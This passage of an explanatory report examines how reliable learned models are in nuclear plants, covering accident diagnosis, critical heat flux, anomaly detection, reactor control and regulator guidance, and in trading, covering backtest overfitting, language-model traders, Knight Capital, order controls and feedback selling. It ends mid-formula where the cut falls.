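Several plants use algorithms in their corrective action programmes. Staff report any problem they notice, from a dripping valve to a failed pump, and an algorithm helps to judge how serious it is and what should happen next. Exelon, a US operator, presented a project of this kind in August 2021, according to the agendas in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

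Operators of boiling water reactors use another model to predict how much moisture the steam will carry to the turbine, where the moisture can damage components and expose workers to more radiation. The model combines plant data with physical constraints, and planners use it when designing the next fuel load. Its developers stressed that nuclear datasets tend to be small. Some utilities also now service equipment when its measured condition calls for it, rather than at fixed intervals.

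Inspection tools that use machine learning are less advanced, although some have reached field trials. They search ultrasonic scans of welds and of the openings in a reactor vessel's upper head, and flag regions that may contain a flaw for an expert to examine. This saves much monotonous work, but if the expert stops looking at the rest of the scan, nobody will find a flaw that the tool missed.

Much of the current activity involves documents. At the NRC's symposium in March 2026, Constellation presented AI-assisted engineering workflows, the Nuclear Energy Institute and Southern Company described a pilot of a tool called RegCheckr, and the research institute EPRI reported on a virtual assistant for the industry.

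Nearly all of these uses belong to the NRC's Levels 1 and 2, where a person has time to check the output. That limits both the harm from a mistake and the benefit. The IAEA notes that a model can do its task well and still save a plant little, because people have to supervise it fully or because it fits badly with existing procedures.

### Diagnosing simulated accidents

A fault-diagnosis model could help operators when dozens of alarms sound at once. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, trained one on a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor. Two of the researchers work for a company that runs a nuclear plant.

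The simulations covered normal operation and three accidents: a loss of coolant, a break in the main steam line, and a ruptured tube in a steam generator (the heat exchanger in which reactor water boils a separate supply). Each accident had 20 versions, with break sizes from 2.5% to 50%. The network takes 26 measurements, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates, over a two-minute window and picks one of the four conditions.

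The network classified 98.8% of test samples correctly, compared with 92.5% for a simpler network. The weaker networks often misclassified a ruptured tube as a loss of coolant, since both let water escape from the reactor's primary cooling circuit. An operator would need to tell them apart because a ruptured tube can let radioactive water into the steam system.

The 98.8% is weaker evidence than it appears. Fang and colleagues chose some of the network's settings by their accuracy on the test data, so the score is probably somewhat too high. The study also covers only 60 separate accidents, because the 17,200 samples of each of the three accident types come from 860 seconds of each of 20 simulations. Even if a network diagnosed 60 independent accidents without a mistake, we could conclude, at 95% confidence, only that its error rate was below about 5%.

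Every simulation also began at full power in the same simulated plant. The researchers didn't test a fault type that was missing from training, a reactor at partial power, a different plant or a real accident, so nobody knows how far the accuracy would fall in those cases. They used a simulator because real fault data are hard to obtain throughout the field. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes a partial remedy in which researchers aligned simulated data with real operating data and could then detect disturbances in the core and estimate where they were.

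### Predicting the limit on heat

The best evidence on how models perform outside their training data comes from an international benchmark on critical heat flux. This is the rate of heating above which boiling water abruptly becomes much less effective at carrying heat away from a surface. The surface then becomes much hotter, and a fuel rod may fail.

Engineers express the margin as a ratio:

margin = critical heat flux / actual heat flux

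Suppose the actual flux is 1,500 kilowatts per square metre and a model predicts a critical flux of 3,000. The margin appears to be 2, but if the true critical flux is 2,500, it is really 1.67. An error like this could lead engineers to approve a design with less protection than they intended, though it wouldn't cause an accident by itself.

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, organised the benchmark. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presents preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. The teams trained their models on 24,579 laboratory measurements from 59 sources, collected over 60 years. The organisers then tested the models on 560 measurements whose results the teams hadn't seen. About 250 of these were outside the range of the training data, mostly because the tubes were wider than 16 millimetres or the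 water flowed faster.

For comparison, the organisers used a conventional lookup table, which gives a critical heat flux for each combination of conditions.

| Test data | Best models' error, compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|
| The public database used for training | A third to a fifth |
| Blind measurements within the training range | A half to a third |
| Blind measurements in wider tubes | About a half |
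| Blind measurements at faster flow | No comparison possible |

The best models kept some of their advantage in wider tubes, but the models as a group were significantly less accurate outside the training range. Neural networks deteriorated more in the wider tubes than models built from decision trees did. The models also disagreed widely wherever measurements were missing, even inside the overall range. A team that had trained only one model would not have seen this disagreement.

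A model can be accurate for the wrong reason. Le Corre and colleagues point out that the length of the heated tube correlates with critical heat flux in the database but doesn't cause it. Almost every team still used length as an input. A model that relies on length may predict well for other tubes from the same laboratories but badly for equipment of a different shape.

That is a concern because a reactor's fuel rods, unlike separate, evenly heated tubes, stand in bundles with water flowing between them and produce more heat at some heights than at others. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (2025) identifies uneven heating as a gap in the first phase, and the second phase will add it, along with more complicated shapes. Researchers have already put learned models into CTF, a program for simulating coolant in a reactor, but *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine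 Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) used 2,458 held-out cases from the same database of evenly heated tubes for a first check.

With a reliable error margin, engineers would at least know when to doubt a prediction. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, explain that a model's uncertainty comes from noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable design and randomness in training. Engineers can usually estimate only the combined effect of these sources. Some of the same researchers compared three common estimation methods on simulated nuclear data and got different error margins for the same task. Wu and colleagues, who include a member of the NRC's staff, consider the subject important and underrated.

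### Detecting anomalies in real reactors

Anomaly detection is easier to test on real data because a detector can learn from normal operation alone. The PUR-1 study described earlier used records from a working research reactor. Its tests included 11 real scrams, which a poor detector might wrongly flag as faults.

In the imitation shutdowns, the researchers first falsified only the neutron count. The control-rod signals and the count's rate of change still indicated steady high power, which contradicted the false count. The researchers then falsified two signals, and finally five. The more signals an attacker or a fault alters consistently, the fewer contradictions remain for a detector to find.

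*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* tests departures that were absent from training, which the diagnosis study did not do. But the researchers constructed those departures themselves, and all the data come from one reactor. The data also include only 11 scrams. Even if a detector correctly treated all of them as harmless, this would show with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate on scrams is below 24%.

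Other projects also use real data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) applies anomaly detection to measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. At ETRR-2, a training and research reactor in Egypt, researchers trained a separate neural network to estimate each sensor's reading in the cooling system. The monitoring system treats a large gap between the reading and the estimate as a sign of a faulty sensor, and can then use the estimate instead. But if the sensor is right and the plant has entered an unfamiliar state, the system would replace a true reading with a false one.

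These results are more realistic than those from simulators, but research reactors are much smaller and simpler than power plants. They also start up and shut down frequently, whereas many power reactors run at steady power for months.

### Controlling a simulated reactor

Researchers have studied using machine learning to control reactors since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). The paper mentions several studies reporting that reinforcement learning did better than conventional controllers with fixed settings when a reactor had to follow changes in power.

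*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) studies a pressurised water reactor whose output has to follow electricity demand. One of the researchers works for Framatome, which designs reactors. The reactor's controller decides when to add boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the coolant and when to dilute it. A conventional optimiser can make these decisions by simulating the next 30 minutes and searching for the best sequence of actions, but a single search may take up to a minute. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate the optimiser in order to get similar decisions much faster.

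The controller has to stop power from concentrating in one half of the core. The measure is the axial offset:

AO = (P₁ − P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the power produced in the two halves of the core, one above the other. The offset must stay within 5 percentage points of its target. If the target is zero, a 52% to 48% split gives an offset of 4%, which is acceptable, but a 53% to 47% split gives 6%, which exceeds the limit.

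The researchers tested the networks on 500 simulated runs and repeated the training 20 times. On their own, the networks broke the limit in a few per cent of runs. The researchers then added a check that calls the optimiser whenever it can't certify the network's proposed actions as safe, like the monitors and fallbacks described earlier. The combined controller called the optimiser on fewer than 1.6% of occasions, ran 6.8 times faster than the optimiser alone, and stayed within the limit in at least 99.8% of runs.

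The researchers then changed the conditions. The networks alone became much worse, while the best version with the check stayed within the limit in more than 98% of runs. Its failure rate rose from at most 1 in 500 to less than 1 in 50. This is good evidence that the check helps but doesn't eliminate the effect of distribution shift. The fallback is a complicated search, which the researchers stop after 30 steps to save time, so it is harder to verify than an ordinary, simpler fallback.

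A related study of the same method, *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), tested it on new runs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The study acknowledges that this is not a strict test of unfamiliar conditions and reports that most violations were relatively small. Slightly exceeding an operating limit in a simulation is much less serious than damaging a core, and a real plant would still have its protection system.

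A check can also fail because its model is wrong. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a learned controller supervises a simulated reactor, and a safety function adjusts the controller's commands to keep the plant within set limits. The function predicts each command's effect with a fast approximate model. In one demonstration, that model slightly underestimated the temperature response, so the function allowed a command that pushed the temperature past its limit in the more detailed simulation.

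The four lines of research differ in how far they go beyond familiar conditions, but none includes a real accident at a power plant.

| Task | Data | Faults or conditions absent from training? | Another plant? | Known fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident diagnosis | One simulator | No | No | Unknown |
| Critical heat flux | Laboratory tubes | Yes, wider tubes and faster flow | Not applicable | Significant, but it varied between models |
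| Anomaly detection on PUR-1 | One research reactor | Yes, artificial ones | No | Unknown for other reactors |
| Load-following control | One simulator | Yes, different operating conditions | No | With the check, failures rose from at most 0.2% of runs to less than 2% |

### Four regions of risk

Regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States set out a shared view in September 2024. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts uses by how much a failure could affect safety or security, and by how much the system does without people. (CNSC is the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission.)

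| | People decide, with the system's help | The system decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: the most freedom to deploy | Region 2: operators must maintain the model so that its performance doesn't decline |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: someone must check outputs thoroughly before using them | Region 4: the system must work properly, or sturdier systems must contain its failures |

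A tool that helps design or maintain safety systems would fall in Region 3. Its users have time to check its output, but an error they miss could stay hidden for years and affect several reactors if they all used it. Region 4 includes learned control and protection algorithms, whose outputs nobody could check in time.

The regulators warn that a use can be riskier than it looks. Suppose a plant uses a model to decide which turbine maintenance jobs it can skip. If less maintenance makes the turbine trip more often, the reactor will have to shut down more often too, even though the turbine is not a safety system. If demands on the protection system rise from one a year to two, the expected number of failures to shut down also doubles, with no change to the protection system itself.

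Moving a model to a new job can have a similar effect. The regulators give the example of operators who train a camera system to detect fires in an auxiliary building and then want to use it in a room with safety equipment. The task is still to detect fires, but the lighting, the equipment and the consequences of a missed fire may differ.

The regulators generally advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse how a simple device fails. Sometimes that will mean not using machine learning. Where a plant does use it, they suggest adding the simplest possible conventional equipment to stop unknown failures from causing harm. They also accept that some uses are worthwhile despite the risk. For example, a robot could replace people who handle radioactive material in a sealed glove box, if the risk of damaging the box is negligible compared with the benefit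 of reducing the workers' radiation dose.

Learned systems are expected to make supervision harder. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of today's control circuits and usually notice when one behaves oddly. They can't do that with a large network, so they may distrust it even when it is right, or trust it so completely that they stop checking.

### No accepted failure probability

The paper's most important statement, at least for protection systems, is that currently "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component." The regulators conclude that a plant may have to get its reliability from the design around the component. They also say that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems, because the systems have far too many internal states.

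This seems stronger than the statistics of testing require. If engineers fix a network's parameters and run 46,050 independent, representative demands without a failure, they can make the same statistical claim as they could for ordinary software, however many internal states the network has. But they usually can't show that the demands were representative, and if the simulator turns out to be wrong, there is little other evidence that a learned component is reliable.

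The regulators' position is therefore reasonable in practice, though it might be more accurate to say that there is currently no accepted way to justify the assumptions behind such a number. This is a problem for the makers of learned protection systems, because ONR expects a number for the most important safety systems.

The paper is not binding. It states that it contains no requirements or guidance, and that one country's acceptance of a system doesn't oblige the others to accept it. The regulators also thought AI standards specific to the nuclear industry were unlikely to be available soon, so they recommended starting from existing standards and identifying their gaps.

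### Guidance since 2024

In a later exercise, the NEA's International RegLab Project brought together regulators, plant operators and technology developers to work through a hypothetical case involving a system that detects anomalies in live plant data. They wrote a mock safety case and examined it over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

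The participants saw benefits in such a system, including earlier detection of problems and lower costs. But they concluded that explainability, the ability to show how a system reached its output, is not enough by itself where safety consequences are high. Plants would still need defence in depth, meaning several independent safety layers. The OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that the participants wanted measurable, auditable justifications and well-governed data that represent the conditions of use.

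Explanations may help engineers catch some of a detector's mistakes, but they don't seem to be enough to establish that it is reliable. If a detector reports that it flagged a pump because of its vibration and temperature, an engineer can judge whether that reason makes sense. But if the detector misses a failing pump, there is no alarm to prompt anyone to ask for an explanation. A sensible explanation today also doesn't show how often the detector will be wrong next year.

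The participants also considered using such a system to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This would move the same model from Region 1 to Region 3, because a mistake could use up part of a safety margin. For this use, they recommended independent barriers, such as a physics model or written rules that must agree with the learned system. RegLab was a structured discussion, so its findings show what regulators and operators would want to see, not how well any detector works. Its report described technical justification as a continuing challenge and called for standards on verification and validation, so the main gap from 2024 remained.

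The NRC has mostly been working out how its existing rules apply to machine learning. The October 2024 review of more than 500 regulatory guides found the rules generally sufficient but identified some areas that may need clarification. The agency has since commissioned a tabletop study of how it might evaluate condition monitoring that uses machine learning, and its researchers presented a draft in March 2026. The NRC is also working with French and German partners on a method for using language models and similar tools to analyze reports of plant events, in which experts still make the judgements.

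The IAEA takes a similar view but doesn't set limits. It advises operators to ask first why a problem needs AI and whether something else would solve it. It also expects models to perform worse as conditions move away from the training data, and says the most complicated ones may be unsuitable where a plant needs formal verification. These recommendations are expert opinions, not an agreement among member states. The agency plans to cover safety and security in a separate publication.

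ONR's published limits for computer-based systems are still the most specific of these positions. None of the regulators has banned machine-learning systems from safety functions, but the evidence they ask for is currently far easier to provide for Region 1 than for Region 4.

### The dispute over pace

Some people think nuclear regulation is too slow, and others fear that governments are weakening it. The three regulators acknowledge in their joint paper that the speed of AI development is somewhat antithetical to the industry's slow and methodical way of making changes.

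In the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a British government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton called for reform, arguing that overlapping regulators and excessive caution had made nuclear projects slower and more expensive without a matching gain in safety. The review covered nuclear regulation as a whole, but its argument also applies to new software. If slow approval leaves plants with older, less capable monitoring equipment, the delay may make them less safe.

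Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf gave the opposing view in *Fission for Algorithms*, a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. They warned that governments were using the electricity needs of AI data centres to justify loosening nuclear safety rules. They also objected to using generative models to speed up licensing, because a safety document is valuable only if it records careful analysis.

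Both sides could be right about different delays. ONR wanted a tenfold increase in testing for the UK EPR, which meant extra work but would also support a much stronger claim. Submitting the same information to two agencies in different formats only adds work. Reformers and their critics disagree mainly about how many existing steps add work without supporting a stronger claim, which is hard to judge from accident records because serious accidents are so rare.

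The use of AI in licensing itself makes the disagreement more pressing. Nuclear News reported in April 2026 that the US Department of Energy had demonstrated a tool from the company Everstar that generates a chapter of a licence application. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* describes the regulator's ambition to use AI to strengthen its reviews of complex licence applications and respond faster.

A licence application contains the safety analysis for a reactor, so an error that its readers miss could have Region 3 consequences. This is so even though drafting a document looks like a Region 1 use, since a person can read it before anyone acts on it. If the applicant and the regulator rely on similar language models, both may also overlook the same omission, which would make the regulator's review a less independent check than it appears.

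## How reliable is a single learned trading system?

A trading firm needs a learned model to earn more than it costs on average and never to place orders that could ruin the firm. There is plenty of evidence on average earnings, and most of it shows a small advantage that shrinks after costs. To prevent ruin, firms rely mainly on conventional limits around the model, because no record of past profits is long enough to rule out a rare disaster.

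### Small advantages and small positions

Suppose a model is right about the direction of a price 52% of the time, and each trade wins or loses the whole amount staked. A firm stakes 1% of its capital on each of 2,500 trades and gets 1,300 right and 1,200 wrong. Its capital grows to 2.4 times the original amount. If it stakes 10% each time, it loses 92% of its capital on the same predictions. Each trade is still favourable on average, but a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves the firm with 99% of what it had, and over 2,500 trades those shortfalls outweigh the benefit of being right more often than wrong.

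The Kelly criterion, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run:

f = W − (1 − W) / R

Here W is the share of trades that win and R is the average gain divided by the average loss. With W = 0.52 and R = 1, the best stake is 4% of capital, and growth stops at a stake of about 8%. A firm that overestimates its model's accuracy by three percentage points, at 55%, would calculate a stake of 10%, the one that loses 92% of capital.

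Avoiding ruin takes far more reliability than making a profit. A program that sends 10,000 orders a day sends about 2.5 million a year. If each order has a one-in-a-million chance of bankrupting the firm, the firm has about a 92% chance of going bankrupt within a year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a risk per order of about four in a billion, close to the baseline the National Academies cite for safety-critical systems. Testing can't establish a rate that low, but a simple program can rule out one kind of ruinous order by rejecting every order above a certain size.

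### How well models predict returns

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, 2020) is the standard comparison of methods. It covers nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016 and uses more than 900 predictors, such as recent price changes and figures from company accounts. The researchers tested how well each model forecast a stock's return over the next month, using the last 30 years of data. The best neural network explained 0.40% of the variation in returns.

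That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.063 between forecast and outcome. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, a forecast has the right sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.063) / π ≈ 52%

Even so, a portfolio that bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that beats cash by 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The portfolio's ratio was much higher because it held many slightly favourable positions at once, so gains on some offset losses on others.

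The 1.35 doesn't include trading costs. If a stock moves by 1% in a day and the model predicts the direction correctly 52% of the time, the average gain is 0.04% of the position, so a cost of 0.05% per trade would turn the gain into a loss. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker found in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023) that much of the profit from such models came from stocks that are hard to trade, including those of very small or financially distressed companies. *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (2022), by Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and colleagues, attributes part of the problem to training models without regard to costs, which leads them to rely on short-lived signals in small stocks. Training them to maximise returns after costs gives better results.

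Returns also fall once other investors know about a pattern. Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov examined 204 published patterns in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (2023). The average pattern earned about 0.04% a month after trading costs and the decline that follows publication. Several methods of combining patterns earned about 0.5% a month, a much smaller advantage than in the backtests. Machine learning is good at combining many weak signals, and doing so still seems worthwhile. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang studied trading on language models' reading of news headlines in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, later revised). They also reported that returns declined as more people adopted the models.

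### Choosing the best of many backtests

A firm that tries enough strategies on the same data will find one that looks excellent by luck. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over T years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. Over five years that is 0.45, so a single unskilled strategy has about a 0.06% chance of reaching 1.45. If the firm tests 1,000 independent unskilled strategies, the best measured ratio will average about 1.45.

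David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). Instead of comparing a strategy with zero, they compare it with the best result that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = σ × [ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) ]

Here N is the number of independent strategies, σ is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 1,000 strategies over five years, the bracket is 3.26 and SR₀ is 1.46, very close to the exact value. The confidence that the chosen strategy did better than luck is then

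Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²) )

where n is the number of returns in the record and both Sharpe ratios are for a single period, such as a day. The skewness s is negative for strategies with rare large losses, and the kurtosis k is high when extreme returns are common. Both make a good Sharpe ratio less convincing.

If the best of the 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6 and its daily returns follow a bell curve, the correction lowers the confidence that it has some skill from 99.98% to about 63%. The strategy would need a ratio of about 2.2 to reach 95% after the correction.

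The correction works only if the firm counts its attempts honestly. If it tries 1,000 strategies but reports ten, SR₀ falls to 0.70, and the lucky strategy with a ratio of 1.45 reaches 95% confidence. Counting is also difficult for learned models, because developers try many network sizes and training settings that produce models too similar to count as independent. No formula can correct for a large loss that hasn't happened yet.

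*Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a model's performance can fall on new data. The researchers trained models to forecast daily price changes for eight large US companies. The model for Charter Communications predicted the right direction on 80.6% of the training days, and trading on it would have returned over 12,000%. On later data it was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.7% for always predicting the more common direction. Its return was 12.2%, compared with 10.7% from holding the stock. The researchers tried four trading rules on each of the eight companies, and only 8 of the 32 combinations beat holding the stock on new daily data.

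Language models can overfit in another way, because their training text may describe what markets did during the period being tested. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that such models can recall economic and market figures from the years their training data cover. A backtest over those years may therefore measure memory rather than forecasting skill. Only results from after the training data end are clearly forecasts.

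### Language models as traders

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues tested trading strategies based on language models over two decades and more than 100 stocks. Most of the advantage reported in earlier studies, which had used fewer stocks and shorter periods, disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. These poor results are more convincing because the models may have memorized data from some of those years, which should have improved their performance.

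*StockBench* (2025), by Yanxu Chen and colleagues, avoids the memory problem by testing models on data from March to June 2025, after their training. The models managed a simulated portfolio of 20 large US stocks, using prices, company figures and news. Most failed to beat buying and holding the stocks, although several did better or took less risk.

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six general language models $10,000 of real money each to trade cryptocurrency contracts in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models could borrow to enlarge their positions. After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four had lost between 31% and 63%, while the price of Bitcoin had hardly changed.

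The contest provides almost no evidence about which model predicts best. Over 17 days, luck alone gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 4.6, so even a very good trader would be hard to distinguish from a lucky one. A trader with a true ratio of 0.5 would need about 11 years of average results to show, at 95% confidence, that it had any skill. The losses are better evidence about position size, because a trader that can lose more than half its money in under three weeks is taking positions that are too large, whatever its skill. Newer models may trade better, but it would take a much longer trial to show this.

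### Stress-testing the whole system

Good average performance on new data doesn't show how a model behaves when its inputs change slightly. Deza and colleagues developed a way to search for harmful changes. Their trading system scores Twitter posts about a company as positive, neutral or negative. A neural network combines 13 measures of those posts with past prices to forecast the day's price change. If the forecast is high enough, a program buys at the opening and sells at the close.

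The search calculates how sensitive the forecast is to each input, changes the most influential one slightly, and repeats. Every input must stay within its historical range, so a simple check for abnormal data wouldn't detect the changes. In one test on the chemical company Celanese, changes that made the model more confident cut the return from 21.3% to 7.7%. For Diamondback Energy, changes that raised the forecasts turned a gain of 43.2% into a loss of 2.1%.

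When the researchers changed the Charter model's inputs to raise its forecasts, the program traded on 75% of days instead of 40%. Its average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%, and the extra trades mostly lost money.

Some changes increased profits, and others had no effect on a trade. For example, a program that buys whenever the forecast is positive will still buy if the forecast falls from 4% to 2%. Deza and colleagues therefore argue that firms should test the whole trading system, not just the forecasting model. That seems right, but their test doesn't show how likely the harmful inputs are. Each input value was within its past range, but the combination might never occur. The results also cover only eight stocks over about half a year.

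Deza and colleagues also mention 2020 losses at some of the most sophisticated quantitative hedge funds. They write that the funds' learned models first hedged too little and then overcompensated, but give no figures or source. Their account closely matches the explanation Renaissance Technologies gave its investors, reported by Bloomberg in 2021, that its models had too little protection when markets collapsed in March 2020 and too much during the recovery. Outsiders can't tell how much of the loss was due to machine learning, so the episode is weak evidence about learned models in particular.

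### Knight Capital

In the best-documented failure of an automated trading system, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The cause was a mistake in installing ordinary software, and machine learning wasn't involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had written new code for the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. The code reused a flag, a marker in each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

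When the market opened, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted those shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

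Knight had several chances to prevent the loss. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders, so the account built up positions worth several billion dollars.

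A learned model installed incorrectly could fail in the same way, and the same automatic limit could contain the damage. The Knight case shows how much a firm can lose when nothing stops its orders, but it doesn't show how often learned models fail.

### What the required controls can catch

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers and dealers with direct access to markets to have controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The firm must control these checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

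The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are more detailed. Firms must test an algorithm before using it or substantially updating it, keep the testing separate from live trading, and introduce it with limits on what it may trade. They must also test whether their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and systems must alert them within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, which the American rule doesn't require by name.

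| Control | What it can catch | What it can miss in a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits on each order | An order for 10 million shares instead of 10,000 | Thousands of normal-sized orders based on a wrong forecast |
| Limits on total capital at risk | A losing position that keeps growing | Losses on positions within the limit |
| Limits on messages and repeated trades | A program stuck in a loop, as at Knight | A slow series of bad trades |
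| Testing before use | Coding errors and failures under heavy load | Market conditions missing from the tests |
| Kill switch | Unexecuted orders, once someone or something triggers it | Losses on shares the firm already holds |

Like the guards around a learned reactor controller, these controls don't depend on how the model works. They protect the firm from ruin only if it sets the limits low enough to keep losses within what it can bear. Suppose a firm with $100 million of capital lets a model hold positions worth $50 million. A 20% fall in their value costs the firm $10 million, which it can survive. If the limit is $600 million and the model reaches it, the same fall costs $120 million and bankrupts the firm, even though the model stayed within its limit.

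Limits cannot make an unprofitable model profitable. A model that loses 0.01% of each position will pass every check in the table even as its losses add up. Firms can catch this by comparing actual returns with expected ones, but a small shortfall may take years to distinguish from bad luck.

Some controls may also be less effective with faster or more autonomous systems. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a British forum of firms and regulators were concerned in February 2026 that AI agents might act too quickly for people to use kill switches in time, and that switching off a system could itself interrupt something essential, such as payments. They also pointed out that AI systems, unlike traditional trading programs, may respond differently each time to the same situation. If so, passing a test once is weaker evidence that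 a system will pass it again. These were members' views, not official policy.

### How much autonomy firms allow

The latest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the two surveys asked different firms somewhat different questions, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector.

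A more detailed set of questions, which 105 firms answered, covered AI agents.

| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents in use | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents for sensitive actions such as executing trades, now or planned within a year | No more than 9% for any one action |

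The 2% is about two firms. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

These figures are compatible with wide use of machine learning in trading. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, cites a Dutch regulator's finding that 80% to 100% of trading algorithms on the exchange group Euronext include machine learning. Many of those models only produce signals for other software or people to use. A firm can therefore rely heavily on learned forecasts and still truthfully report that it has no autonomous trading agents.

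People outside the regulators can't easily know how often learned trading systems fail. Gupta and colleagues explain that firms report trading incidents to regulators in confidence, so public databases of AI incidents miss many of them. Knight is well known partly because its loss was too large to hide, and smaller failures of learned models may never have become public.

Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the survey consider highly material, up from 35% in 2024. For those systems, Legal 500 reports, 81% of firms rely on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Only about half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems. Consortium members said suppliers often change their models at short notice, so a firm's earlier test results may no longer apply.

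## What happens when many trading models react to one another?

When a firm tests a trading model on past prices, the model's trades don't affect those prices. In a live market, one firm's sale lowers the price for everyone else, and other firms' models may respond by selling too. The market can then fall much further than any of the models' makers expected, even if every model works as intended.

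### Ten firms with the same limit

Suppose ten firms each hold $1 billion of the same shares, bought with $200 million of their own capital and $800 million of borrowed money. Each follows a sensible risk limit of holding no more than five times its capital. The market is thin, so every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 3%.

Bad news then lowers the price by 2%. Each firm loses $20 million, leaving it with $180 million of capital and $980 million of shares. Its limit is now $900 million of shares, so it sells $80 million. Together the firms sell $800 million, which lowers the price by another 2.4% and pushes them all over their limits again.

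| Round | Sales by the ten firms | Further fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | None | 2.0% |
| 1 | $800 million | 2.4% |
| 2 | $864 million | 2.6% |
| 3 | $821 million | 2.5% |
| 4 | $679 million | 2.0% |
| 5 | $493 million | 1.5% |
| All later rounds | About $760 million | 2.3% |

The price ends up about 14% lower, and each firm has lost more than half its capital. At the start, each fall is related to the one before by

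next fall = (L − 1) × H × m × last fall

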